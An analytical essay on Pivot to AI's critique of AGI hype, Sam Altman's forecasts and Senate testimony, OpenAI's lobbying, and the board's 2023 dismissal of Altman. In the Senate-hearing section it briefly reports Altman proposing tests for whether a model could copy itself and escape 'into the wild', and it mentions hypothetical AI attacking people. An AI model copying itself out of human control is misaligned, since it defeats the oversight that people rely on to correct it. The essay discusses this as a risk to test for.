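# Amy Castor and Pivot to AI on AGI claims and the rhetoric of AI company leaders

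## Who writes Pivot to AI and what AI company leaders have claimed

Pivot to AI is a news site and podcast about the failings of the artificial intelligence industry. It grew out of a few 2023 blog posts by Amy Castor and David Gerard, who were already known for attacking cryptocurrency. Much of their criticism concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, has predicted for years that machines will take over most of what people do, and since 2025 he has written as if AGI were close. Castor and Gerard argue that such talk is mainly marketing and fundraising, and that the products do far less than their makers claim.

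### From cryptocurrency to AI

In the biography on his website, Gerard describes himself as a retired Unix system administrator whose job included tracking new technologies "and advising against the bad ones". He comes from Australia and lives in east London. He wrote *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), a book on cryptocurrency that shares its title with his news blog, and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), about Facebook's attempt to launch its own currency. Castor is a freelance writer and researcher who appears to have started out more sympathetic to cryptocurrency. Her old contributor page at Bitcoin Magazine, *Amy Castor*, has 103 posts and a note that she "enthusiastically follows Bitcoin and Ethereum". By early 2023 she and Gerard were covering the industry's failures. Gerard's posts tagged with her name include a series of round-ups from January to May of that year, most of them headed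 "Crypto collapse", on the bankrupt exchange FTX, the failed lender Celsius and the troubles of Binance.

On 3 June 2023 they published "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI", a joke on their series title. Castor and Gerard (2023) wrote in *Crypto collapse?* that half of the crypto business was moving into AI and crypto news was slow, so they would try it too. They decided that AI was "the same grift", often involving the same people. The post covers lawyers who filed briefs full of precedents that ChatGPT had made up, an eating-disorder helpline that replaced its newly unionised staff with a chatbot, and a story about a murderous military drone that turned out to be a thought experiment. Several paragraphs are about Altman. They end by promising to return to crypto next time.

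They were back on AI by September. "Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain" appeared on Castor's site on 12 September 2023, while Gerard, in *Pivot to AI*, posted only a pointer and a list of its topics, among them "AI is made of people" and "The LLM is for spam". November brought two more posts, three days apart, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and the company then took him back. On Gerard's blog, Castor and Gerard, in *Pivot to AI: Replacing Sam Altman with a very small shell script*, offered their theory of the dismissal. On Castor's, Castor and Gerard, in *Pivot to AI: Microsoft looks into taking over Torment Nexus development*, followed the fight to reinstate him. ("Torment Nexus" is internet shorthand for an invention that a company builds even though the story it comes from was a warning.)

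Another Pivot to AI post followed in April 2024, and then the series got its own site, whose hello-world post is dated 22 June 2024. Two days later Gerard announced the site on his blog as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", a reference to Molly White's running log of cryptocurrency disasters. Podcast versions came later, mostly three to eight minutes long. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* lists 374 of them. In June 2025 a new episode came out every day, including weekends; by May 2026 the schedule was "every weekday". The podcast's tagline, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", reworks a sticker that Castor and Gerard were giving their patrons in 2023, "Bitcoin: It Can't Be That Stupid". Gerard was still comparing AI to crypto in February 2026, when he gave a post the subheading "AI is still Crypto 2."

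The 2023 posts from June and September and both from November open with the names of Amy Castor and David Gerard. Authorship is less clear after that. Gerard's blog puts "by David Gerard" under every headline, even on posts that both writers signed, so that byline on the April 2024 post doesn't show that he wrote it alone. The two were still working together that summer, because the blog index ooh.directory lists both their names on the first part of an investigation into the cryptocurrency company Tether and the data-centre firm Northern Data, published in July 2024. That October, the podcaster Stilgherrian introduced Gerard as "co-editor" of Pivot to AI, which implies that there was another editor.

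Castor's role is hard to trace after that. Gerard's biography describes him as writing the site and making its YouTube channel, with no mention of her, and the *Pivot to AI* podcast listing names only him. Headlines still use "we" ("we think the AI bubble keeps going until 2027", from August 2025), but so do many people who blog alone. The public bylines don't show whether Castor wrote much of the later site, edited it, or had no part in it. The four joint posts of 2023 are therefore the safe guide to what both of them argued, and the podcast is a guide to Gerard's views.

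### What the words mean

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It picks up grammar and geography during training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, rather than from rules written by hand. Castor and Gerard call the result "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". The system "has no idea of truth or falsity", they wrote in June 2023, so it produces correct and incorrect answers by the same process. Few people dispute this description of the mechanism, but there is disagreement about how much a machine can learn to do by predicting text.

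Researchers and companies compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks that a computer can check by running the code. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, and companies tend to announce a new model with a table of these scores.

AGI is harder to define because people use different standards for it. OpenAI's usual definition, as Time reported it in 2025, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition and still fail at tasks nobody pays for. Fortune (2025) used a stricter definition, under which the machine must understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser definition, a system that can tackle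 increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A claim to be close to AGI can be true under Altman's definition but false under Fortune's, so whether the claims below are true depends partly on which definition each speaker had in mind.

Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human. The "singularity" refers to a period in which such technology transforms life at runaway speed. Fortune (2026) traces the word's popularity to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

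Castor and Gerard reject the term "artificial intelligence" itself. "There is no such thing as 'artificial intelligence'", they wrote in their first post, arguing that the phrase, in use since the 1950s, has never referred to any particular technology. In their view, expert systems, Google Translate, Tesla's Full Self-Driving and large language models share only a marketing label.

### What the company leaders have said

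OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the stated purpose of developing AGI for the benefit of humanity. Altman's best-known early forecast is his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which readers were sharing by 17 March of that year. The original Moore's Law was a 1965 prediction about how quickly engineers could fit more transistors onto a chip. Altman borrowed the name for a future in which goods in general keep getting cheaper at a similar pace. Within five years, he wrote, "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps serve as companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery. The passage, which Clark (2023) copied to a mailing list in *Moore's law for Everything*, goes on to describe a "recursive loop of innovation", in which smart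 machines help people make smarter machines and so speed up the process.

In the essay, Altman also proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out the proceeds. He warned in the opening paragraphs, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Moore's Law for Everything* extract, that power would shift from labor to capital and that most people would end up worse off unless governments adapted.

In early January 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post about OpenAI's history that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". His critics quote this claim more than any other he has made. He added that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim past AGI at superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else."

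Two weeks later, Altman tried to calm people down. He and other OpenAI staff had been promoting a new series of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and some followers took the teasers as a sign that the company had already reached AGI. On 20 January he complained about the hype online, denied that OpenAI had built AGI or was about to release it, and asked people to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune reported the same day. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with his earlier statement, because OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it.

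On 9 February 2025 Altman set out his reasoning in a post called "Three Observations". The first observation was that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", the resources being mainly computing power and data. A logarithm rises by equal steps when the quantity underneath it multiplies. If Altman is right, going from 1 unit of resources to 10 buys the same improvement as going from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Progress never stops, but each step costs ten times as much as the last. (Castor and Gerard had attributed roughly this view to him in 2023, namely that bigger systems with more data would get to AGI, and had called it ridiculous.)

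Altman gave two justifications for costs that multiply like that. The first was that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That compounds to a factor of about 32 over eighteen months, compared with the factor of two he gave for Moore's Law. The second was that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows even faster than the costs. He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. His example, a software agent, was more modest than these claims. It could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He said it would need lots of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things, but asked readers to imagine a million such agents.

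The boldest text in the record is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back, and "takeoff" is jargon for the stage when AI progress starts to drive further progress. Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He said that agents that could do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems able to work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also claimed that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. Returning to the loop from the 2021 essay, he said that scientists were using AI to do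 AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was different from a system rewriting its own code unaided.

Altman also hedged a good deal in the essay. He wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He put solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people collectively want over the long term, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Near the end he described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

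Also on 10 June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was personally recruiting a new "superintelligence" team. Three days later, Gerard listed the story as a source for an episode on Meta's investment in Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI" and forecast that such AI could arrive by 2027.

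By August 2025 Altman had become less keen on the term, though not on the prospect, and told an interviewer that AGI was "not a super-useful term". In a 23 September post, "Abundant Intelligence", he described his vision of a factory that could produce a gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) of new AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer.

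In July 2026 he was looking beyond superintelligence. Fortune reported him as saying that he was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

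## The argument that AGI claims serve to raise money and shape regulation

Castor and Gerard never set out their case against people like Altman as a formal argument. Pieced together from their posts of June and September 2023, it goes roughly like this:

1. "AI" is a marketing label for technologies that have little to do with each other.
2. The systems on sale under that label are nowhere near AGI.
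3. The people who talk up AGI gain from it, through investment and through rules that would favour their own companies.
4. Those people don't act as if they believed their own warnings.

Castor and Gerard conclude that the talk about AGI is mainly a sales pitch, including the frightening parts. A warning that a product might end civilisation is also a claim that the product is very powerful. They opened the September post with a joke by Chris Martin, in which Ronald McDonald tells people he owns a bunker because the next burger might be too delicious for society to survive.

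The point about the label is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The technologies that supposedly have "nothing to do with each other" include transformers and large language models, but a transformer is the type of neural network that ChatGPT runs on. Castor and Gerard's complaint that the words are vague is stronger. They quoted a tweet in which Altman described AI as "software that we don't quite know how to build yet", and two years later Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, repeated to the Senate that AGI had no firm definition. Vague terms help a seller because nobody can prove that he failed to deliver what he promised, but their vagueness isn't evidence of how good the software is.

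Castor and Gerard wrote in June 2023 that the technology was "not within a million miles" of taking over the world. They saw no reason to expect that more data would make autocomplete think like a person. Altman also compared the models to "auto-complete functions" on a phone, only much larger and more complex, in his written evidence to the Senate that year, extracted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. The dispute is over what the extra size can achieve. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That supported Castor and Gerard at the time, but the question was about one route to AGI, not how soon it might arrive by any route, and the answers predate everything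 the companies released in 2026.

### Investors and the missing exit

The September 2023 post explains how venture capital firms make money. They back many young companies, expect most of them to fail, and rely on a few that they can sell or list on a stock market at a high price. Their earnings therefore depend on what buyers think of a company on the day of the sale. Castor and Gerard called this "professional gambling" and argued that it rewards hype, since a start-up can find a buyer without making anything that works.

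Venture capitalists put more than $40 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2023, $11 billion of it in May alone, even as their total funding of start-ups fell by half from a year earlier. The US Department of Defense, which had paid for most of the earlier AI booms, asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget. Under the heading "The AI winter will be privatized," Castor and Gerard predicted that private investors would take the loss when the collapse came.

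Castor and Gerard compared the promotion of AI to that of cryptocurrency, partly because the same people kept appearing in both. Sequoia Capital, which had published a glowing profile of the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had moved on to AI, as had the crypto investor Paradigm. Altman had his own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin. Hive Blockchain, a mining company with video cards it no longer needed for Ethereum, renamed itself Hive Digital Technologies and began using them for AI. The renaming reminded Castor and Gerard of 2017, when the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain and its shares rose 394 percent.

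Castor and Gerard thought AI was a worse bet than crypto in one respect. Crypto investors could sell their tokens to the public through exchanges such as Coinbase, but AI investors had no tokens to sell, and many of their start-ups did little more than pass queries on to OpenAI. Castor and Gerard saw no way out for these investors "beyond finding a greater fool", meaning someone who overpays in the hope of reselling at a higher price.

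The overlap in people between crypto and AI doesn't prove much. Investors chase whatever is rising, and Sequoia's misjudgment of FTX has no bearing on whether ChatGPT works. Castor and Gerard also half concede a difference between the two. "The tech itself is interesting and does things", they wrote in June, and in September they reported that GitHub encouraged its own staff to use its AI coding assistant. A speculative token is worth what the next buyer will pay for it, whereas a chatbot company can charge its users. Altman told senators in 2023 that subscribers and software developers were already paying OpenAI. Such revenue gives investors some hope of a return that doesn't depend on finding a buyer who will overpay, though it doesn't make the business profitable.

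Their November 2023 post on Microsoft contains a better version of the argument. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and Castor and Gerard thought its real interest was in renting out computing power to anyone building AI products, "whether or not they even work". A company in that position can profit without selling its stake as long as demand for computing lasts, so it benefits when other people believe something enormous is coming.

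Their timing was poor. In September 2023 they wrote that the technology was "running out of steam" and cited a 10 percent drop in visits to the ChatGPT website that June. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). At the same hearing Senator Ted Cruz counted over $1 trillion in new AI projects that year, including $500 billion for Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI and Oracle. These were announced sums, so they aren't directly comparable with the $40 billion that investors had paid out in 2023. By August 2025 Pivot to AI had changed its forecast, giving the bubble until 2027 in a headline. No general collapse had come by December 2026, so that forecast is still open. The 2023 post gave no date and so isn't flatly wrong, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a much shorter boom.

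### What AGI is worth in a contract

The argument so far is about AI in general, but AI Now argues that the promise of AGI in particular keeps the money coming. Large models improve when companies add data and computing power, it says, and both are expensive, so the companies need investors to keep believing in the next, bigger model. If AGI always seems close, there is always a reason to pay for one more step. This is consistent with Altman's own "Three Observations". If each step costs ten times as much as the last, OpenAI has to persuade somebody that the next step is worth ten times more.

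AI Now also offers a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative promised broad advances in AI, also relied on scaling up computing power and data, and failed by its own standards. But AI Now exaggerates too when it writes that companies "constantly assert" that AGI is months or weeks away. It cites Altman's January 2025 post, which gave no such date.

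The most concrete evidence is in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to a December 2024 TechCrunch report that AI Now cites, the two companies defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A popular product of modest intelligence could meet that definition even if a far more intelligent system that lost money did not. OpenAI's public definition is very different and doesn't mention profit. The agreement strongly supports the view that these companies use AGI as a commercial term. But people don't usually negotiate over something they consider a mere slogan, so the clause also suggests that both companies thought AI worth $100 billion might really be built.

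The later podcast listings have the same theme. Gerard criticized the $2 billion that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, raised for his new company. AI Now uses the same company as an example of AGI as a sales pitch, citing a March 2025 Wall Street Journal headline about its $30 billion valuation one year after he left OpenAI. Gerard also criticized a Microsoft statement about superintelligence, which he listed in his sources next to the terms of use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

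A motive to exaggerate doesn't make the claims false. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and some drugs do work. Altman's motive is a good reason not to take his word for it and to look for evidence from people who aren't raising money, but it can't replace that evidence. To show that his claims are hype, Castor and Gerard also need their claim that the systems are nowhere near AGI. If they are wrong about that, they have only explained why people said something true.

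### Altman before the Senate

The argument also holds that AGI claims help AI company leaders shape regulation. The main example is Altman's appearance before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. By Castor and Gerard's account, he told the senators that his autocomplete system threatened the continued existence of the human race, and that they should therefore require large providers such as OpenAI to get a license before deploying it.

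The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), doesn't support the first part. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman the line about humanity's existence as something Altman had once said. It concerned "superhuman machine intelligence", not ChatGPT. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was. In reply, Altman called GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it would automate some jobs away and create better ones.

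Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype who was testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal had just given him an opening to warn of extinction, but Altman changed the subject, which suggests he hadn't come to persuade the Senate of that risk.

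Altman went further when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to kill everybody. He proposed testing models for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the case for licensing rested on models getting closer to AGI, which he said might take a long time, rather than on what they could do that day.

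Castor and Gerard are largely right about what Altman asked for. He wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. They called this a "regulatory moat". Licensing requires tests, audits and lawyers, and a rich company can absorb costs that would put a small one out of business. Marcus warned of the same danger at the hearing, saying that rules could be so heavy that "only the big players can do it".

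Castor and Gerard leave out Altman's answer to this. He said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules shouldn't slow down start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. This is only a partial answer, because a small company would be exempt from the licence only until about the time it became a threat to OpenAI. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that having fewer of them to watch had benefits as well as dangers.

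Still, the witnesses' positions on regulation didn't follow their commercial interests. Marcus, who had no leading chatbot to protect, agreed "absolutely" that there should be a licensing agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery, whose company had a lot to sell, said existing regulators should oversee AI. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid "enough for health insurance". That rules out the simplest version of the theory, that he was promoting his own shares, but a chief executive can still want capital and favorable rules for a company he doesn't own any of.

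### Europe, and a change of position

Castor and Gerard added that Altman was at the same time threatening to pull out of Europe unless the EU regulated OpenAI the way he wanted. Altman did threaten to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that on 24 May 2023 he said the draft AI Act would be "overregulating", and that OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operations in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after the threat, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Castor and Gerard's account, published eight days after that, doesn't mention that he had backed down.

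Much better evidence for this argument came on 20 June 2023, when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 as "high risk", a category that carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have put AI systems in the category if their text or pictures could pass for human work. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

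OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The documents don't prove that its lobbying caused the changes, since Google and Microsoft were seeking similar ones. But they fit Castor and Gerard's claim, two weeks earlier, that Altman would rather have regulators deal with imaginary problems than with what AI companies were already doing. He proposed licences for future machines in Washington while his company sought lighter duties for its existing products in Brussels. Someone who honestly believed that danger grows with capability could hold both positions, though that belief would also be convenient for OpenAI.

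In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, at a hearing about beating China, before what Fortune (2025) called "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". He now said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", Lima-Strong reported. Asked whether a federal agency should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it." Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023, wrote about what he called Altman's about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), published on the second anniversary of their joint appearance. A commentator quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guessed that Altman was "just doing his best to represent his business" and to fit in with the mood.

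That guess may well be right, but it seems at odds with the argument that licences were meant to shut out OpenAI's competitors, because Altman dropped the idea while he still had competitors. His reversal fits a looser theory, that he tells each government what it would like to hear.

By September 2026 the tone had shifted again. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's unreleased Astra model a "productive process" and said that closer contact with governments would matter more as AI advanced. The same month, the Associated Press reported that AI company leaders publicly supported slowing development. Critics could read this as self-interest too, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies might keep them in the lead. But if critics treat asking for regulation, opposing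 it and asking for a slowdown as proof of the same motive, nothing a company leader says could count as evidence against that motive. A better test would be whether the companies give anything up, for example by declining to release a profitable product.

### Who paid for the Statement on AI Risk

Altman also promoted the "Statement on AI Risk", a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Castor and Gerard say got about 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and at his own company, Asana, which Castor and Gerard say was largely funded by Altman. They conclude that the statement was the work of "the same small group of tech funders",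 who wanted the public to worry about science fiction and not about their businesses.

Castor and Gerard cite no source in the post for the 90 percent or for the size of Altman's stake in Asana. Even if both are correct, the connection is weaker than it sounds, because an investor in Asana doesn't get to decide which charities its founder supports. The organiser's funding also doesn't explain why people signed, including those Castor and Gerard themselves call "past AI luminaries". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then, under criticism, explained that he supported a milder reading of the sentence. It is fair to object that the statement is so short that people could sign it while meaning quite different things, but that objection has nothing to do with money.

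### Guns, gold and a patch of land

Castor and Gerard also accuse Altman of not acting on his warnings. They ask why anyone should give him money and a protected market instead of shutting OpenAI down if he thinks his product could destroy humanity. At the 2023 hearing he rejected a six-month pause in development, although he said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time and that he expected some future discovery to warrant a pause. He defended releasing models by saying that people need time to get used to them while they are still weak, and that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. That reasoning permits everything OpenAI wanted to do anyway, but someone worried about AI could also believe it.

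The June 2023 post includes evidence that complicates this argument. Castor and Gerard make fun of Altman for telling the New Yorker in 2016 that he had stockpiled guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur to fly to, in case of a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI "that attacks us". He was spending his own money on his fears six years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 had already warned that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". The new nonprofit did need donors, and alarm can encourage donations, so the early dates don't rule out fundraising as a motive. But in 2015 OpenAI had no chatbot to advertise and no market position that licensing rules could protect.

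## Whether the leaders believe what they say: Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023

Someone who says AGI is coming may believe it, may believe it and also get rich by saying so, or may be selling something he privately doubts. He is deceiving people about AGI only in the last case, but Castor and Gerard call nearly all AI promotion "grift", and the word doesn't fit everyone they describe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest exception. He founded the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he believes that a rogue AI is the greatest threat to humanity. Castor and Gerard have a low opinion of his ideas, and they caricature his only remedy as everyone giving his institute all their money. But they stress that he is "completely sincere" and "not a charlatan", and add that this may be scarier. They therefore accept that a person can raise money by predicting the end of the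 world and sincerely believe the prediction.

Castor and Gerard take a similar view of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and includes many people worried about AI. They call it "part of the same cult". They were less sure about investors, writing in June 2023 that it wasn't clear whether venture capitalists believed their own pitch.

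They contradict themselves on whether Altman's fear of AI is sincere. In June they called it "entirely vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. In November they wrote that he "was an AI doomer", though a milder one than his colleagues, and that he had promised more than OpenAI could deliver. They didn't explain the change.

### The theory that Altman didn't believe enough

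On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Castor and Gerard were struck by how blunt this was. Companies usually announce the departure of even a dishonest chief executive politely, and most people assumed a scandal was about to come out. Castor and Gerard suspected a simpler explanation, that "the AI doom cultists" had removed Altman "for not being enough of a cultist".

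They based this on who sat on the board. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six seats. Castor and Gerard described Ilya Sutskever as a believer in Yudkowsky's kind of AI safety, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley as effective altruists. The remaining director, Adam D'Angelo, didn't seem to be a doomer, so they presumed that Sutskever had talked him into dismissing Altman. They also counted Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who became interim chief executive, among Yudkowsky's believers. They thought Altman's search for yet more funding had upset all these people.

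The accusation of dishonesty didn't fit this story, so they explained it away. They wrote that Yudkowsky's followers routinely call people liars for not accepting their pitch, so the board's statement might be less damning than it looked. They gave no example of a director doing this, and their reading dismissed the only reason the board had given.

Even Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, supported the theory, blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", as Fortune (2023) reported. In their next post, Castor and Gerard warned readers that venture capitalists were trying to influence press coverage on Altman's behalf, but their own explanation was close to Khosla's.

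That second post, written on the Monday, is more careful. Castor and Gerard admitted that nobody had revealed exactly why the board had acted, and they relied on what past and present employees had told the Atlantic. According to those employees, the trouble began when ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI customers and a clear path to profit. Idealists like Sutskever feared that AI would take over the world, while Altman and Brockman wanted to release more products, sometimes before the products were ready. At the 2022 holiday party, Sutskever had led the staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI!"

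By then the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who put the probability of AI doom at 5% to 50%. Castor and Gerard mocked him for never showing how he got those numbers, and suggested that people like him make them up to "announce scary numbers in a confident voice". Their complaint is fair, because nobody can check a probability given without any reasoning. But a range that wide isn't very confident, and sounds more like an admission that he doesn't know.

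Castor and Gerard placed Shear, the board's choice to replace Altman, with the idealists, but he didn't sound much like one. He said that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He later told an interviewer that he saw no significant difference between Altman's views and the board's on how soon AGI might come or how dangerous it would be. However, Shear wasn't at OpenAI when the directors decided to remove Altman, and he ruled out only a "specific" disagreement, so safety may still have played a part.

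### What the directors said afterwards

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the board hadn't dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. That counts against both parts of Castor and Gerard's guess, the clash of beliefs and the overselling. The firm blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that the board's original statement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

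OpenAI didn't release the full report, and the board that issued the summary had just declared its full confidence in Altman. But Toner, who had no reason to protect him, had already said much the same. After stepping down from the board in late 2023, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She also told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*.

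In May 2024 Toner gave examples on a podcast. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* goes through them one at a time. She said that:

- the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter;
- Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund;
- he repeatedly gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes;
- he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

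Fortune (2024) reported that the last of these followed a paper Toner had co-written that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. The four included D'Angelo, the only one Castor and Gerard couldn't place in the cult.

The evaluation gives reasons to doubt her account. In its assessment, the directors weren't told about ChatGPT in advance, but this probably wasn't misconduct, because the underlying model had been available for months and nobody expected the chatbot to take off. OpenAI said the fund was in Altman's name only for convenience and gave him no financial interest. The evaluation calls the public evidence for the alleged lie about Toner "far from decisive", and Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection.

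### Sutskever under oath

Much more came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. His lawyers questioned Sutskever, the central figure in Castor and Gerard's theory, on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is the best available guide to what he was thinking.

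Before the dismissal, Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wanted Altman fired. He had been considering it for at least a year, waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He thought D'Angelo had probably asked him for the memo, so D'Angelo doesn't seem to have acted simply because Sutskever persuaded him.

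The examples he discussed were mostly about management. Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to take over all of its research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither accepted nor refused. One example involved whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through an internal safety review, but the charge was that Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion.

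The memo is good evidence of why Sutskever wanted Altman out, but weaker evidence that Altman did what it describes. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people involved because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He now says he didn't really know whether Altman had opposed the safety review.

The supposed cultists also disagreed with each other. Sutskever thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported removing her. The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

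The best evidence for something like Castor and Gerard's view is the merger talks and Toner's reply to OpenAI's executives. When they warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, she said this would be consistent with its mission. According to The Decoder, she explained the remark as a response to intimidation by an OpenAI lawyer, but it's still hard to imagine the director of an ordinary company making it. The directors' beliefs about AGI clearly affected how much damage they were prepared to risk, even if those beliefs weren't why they fired Altman.

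### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Toner said in video testimony that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied being dishonest.

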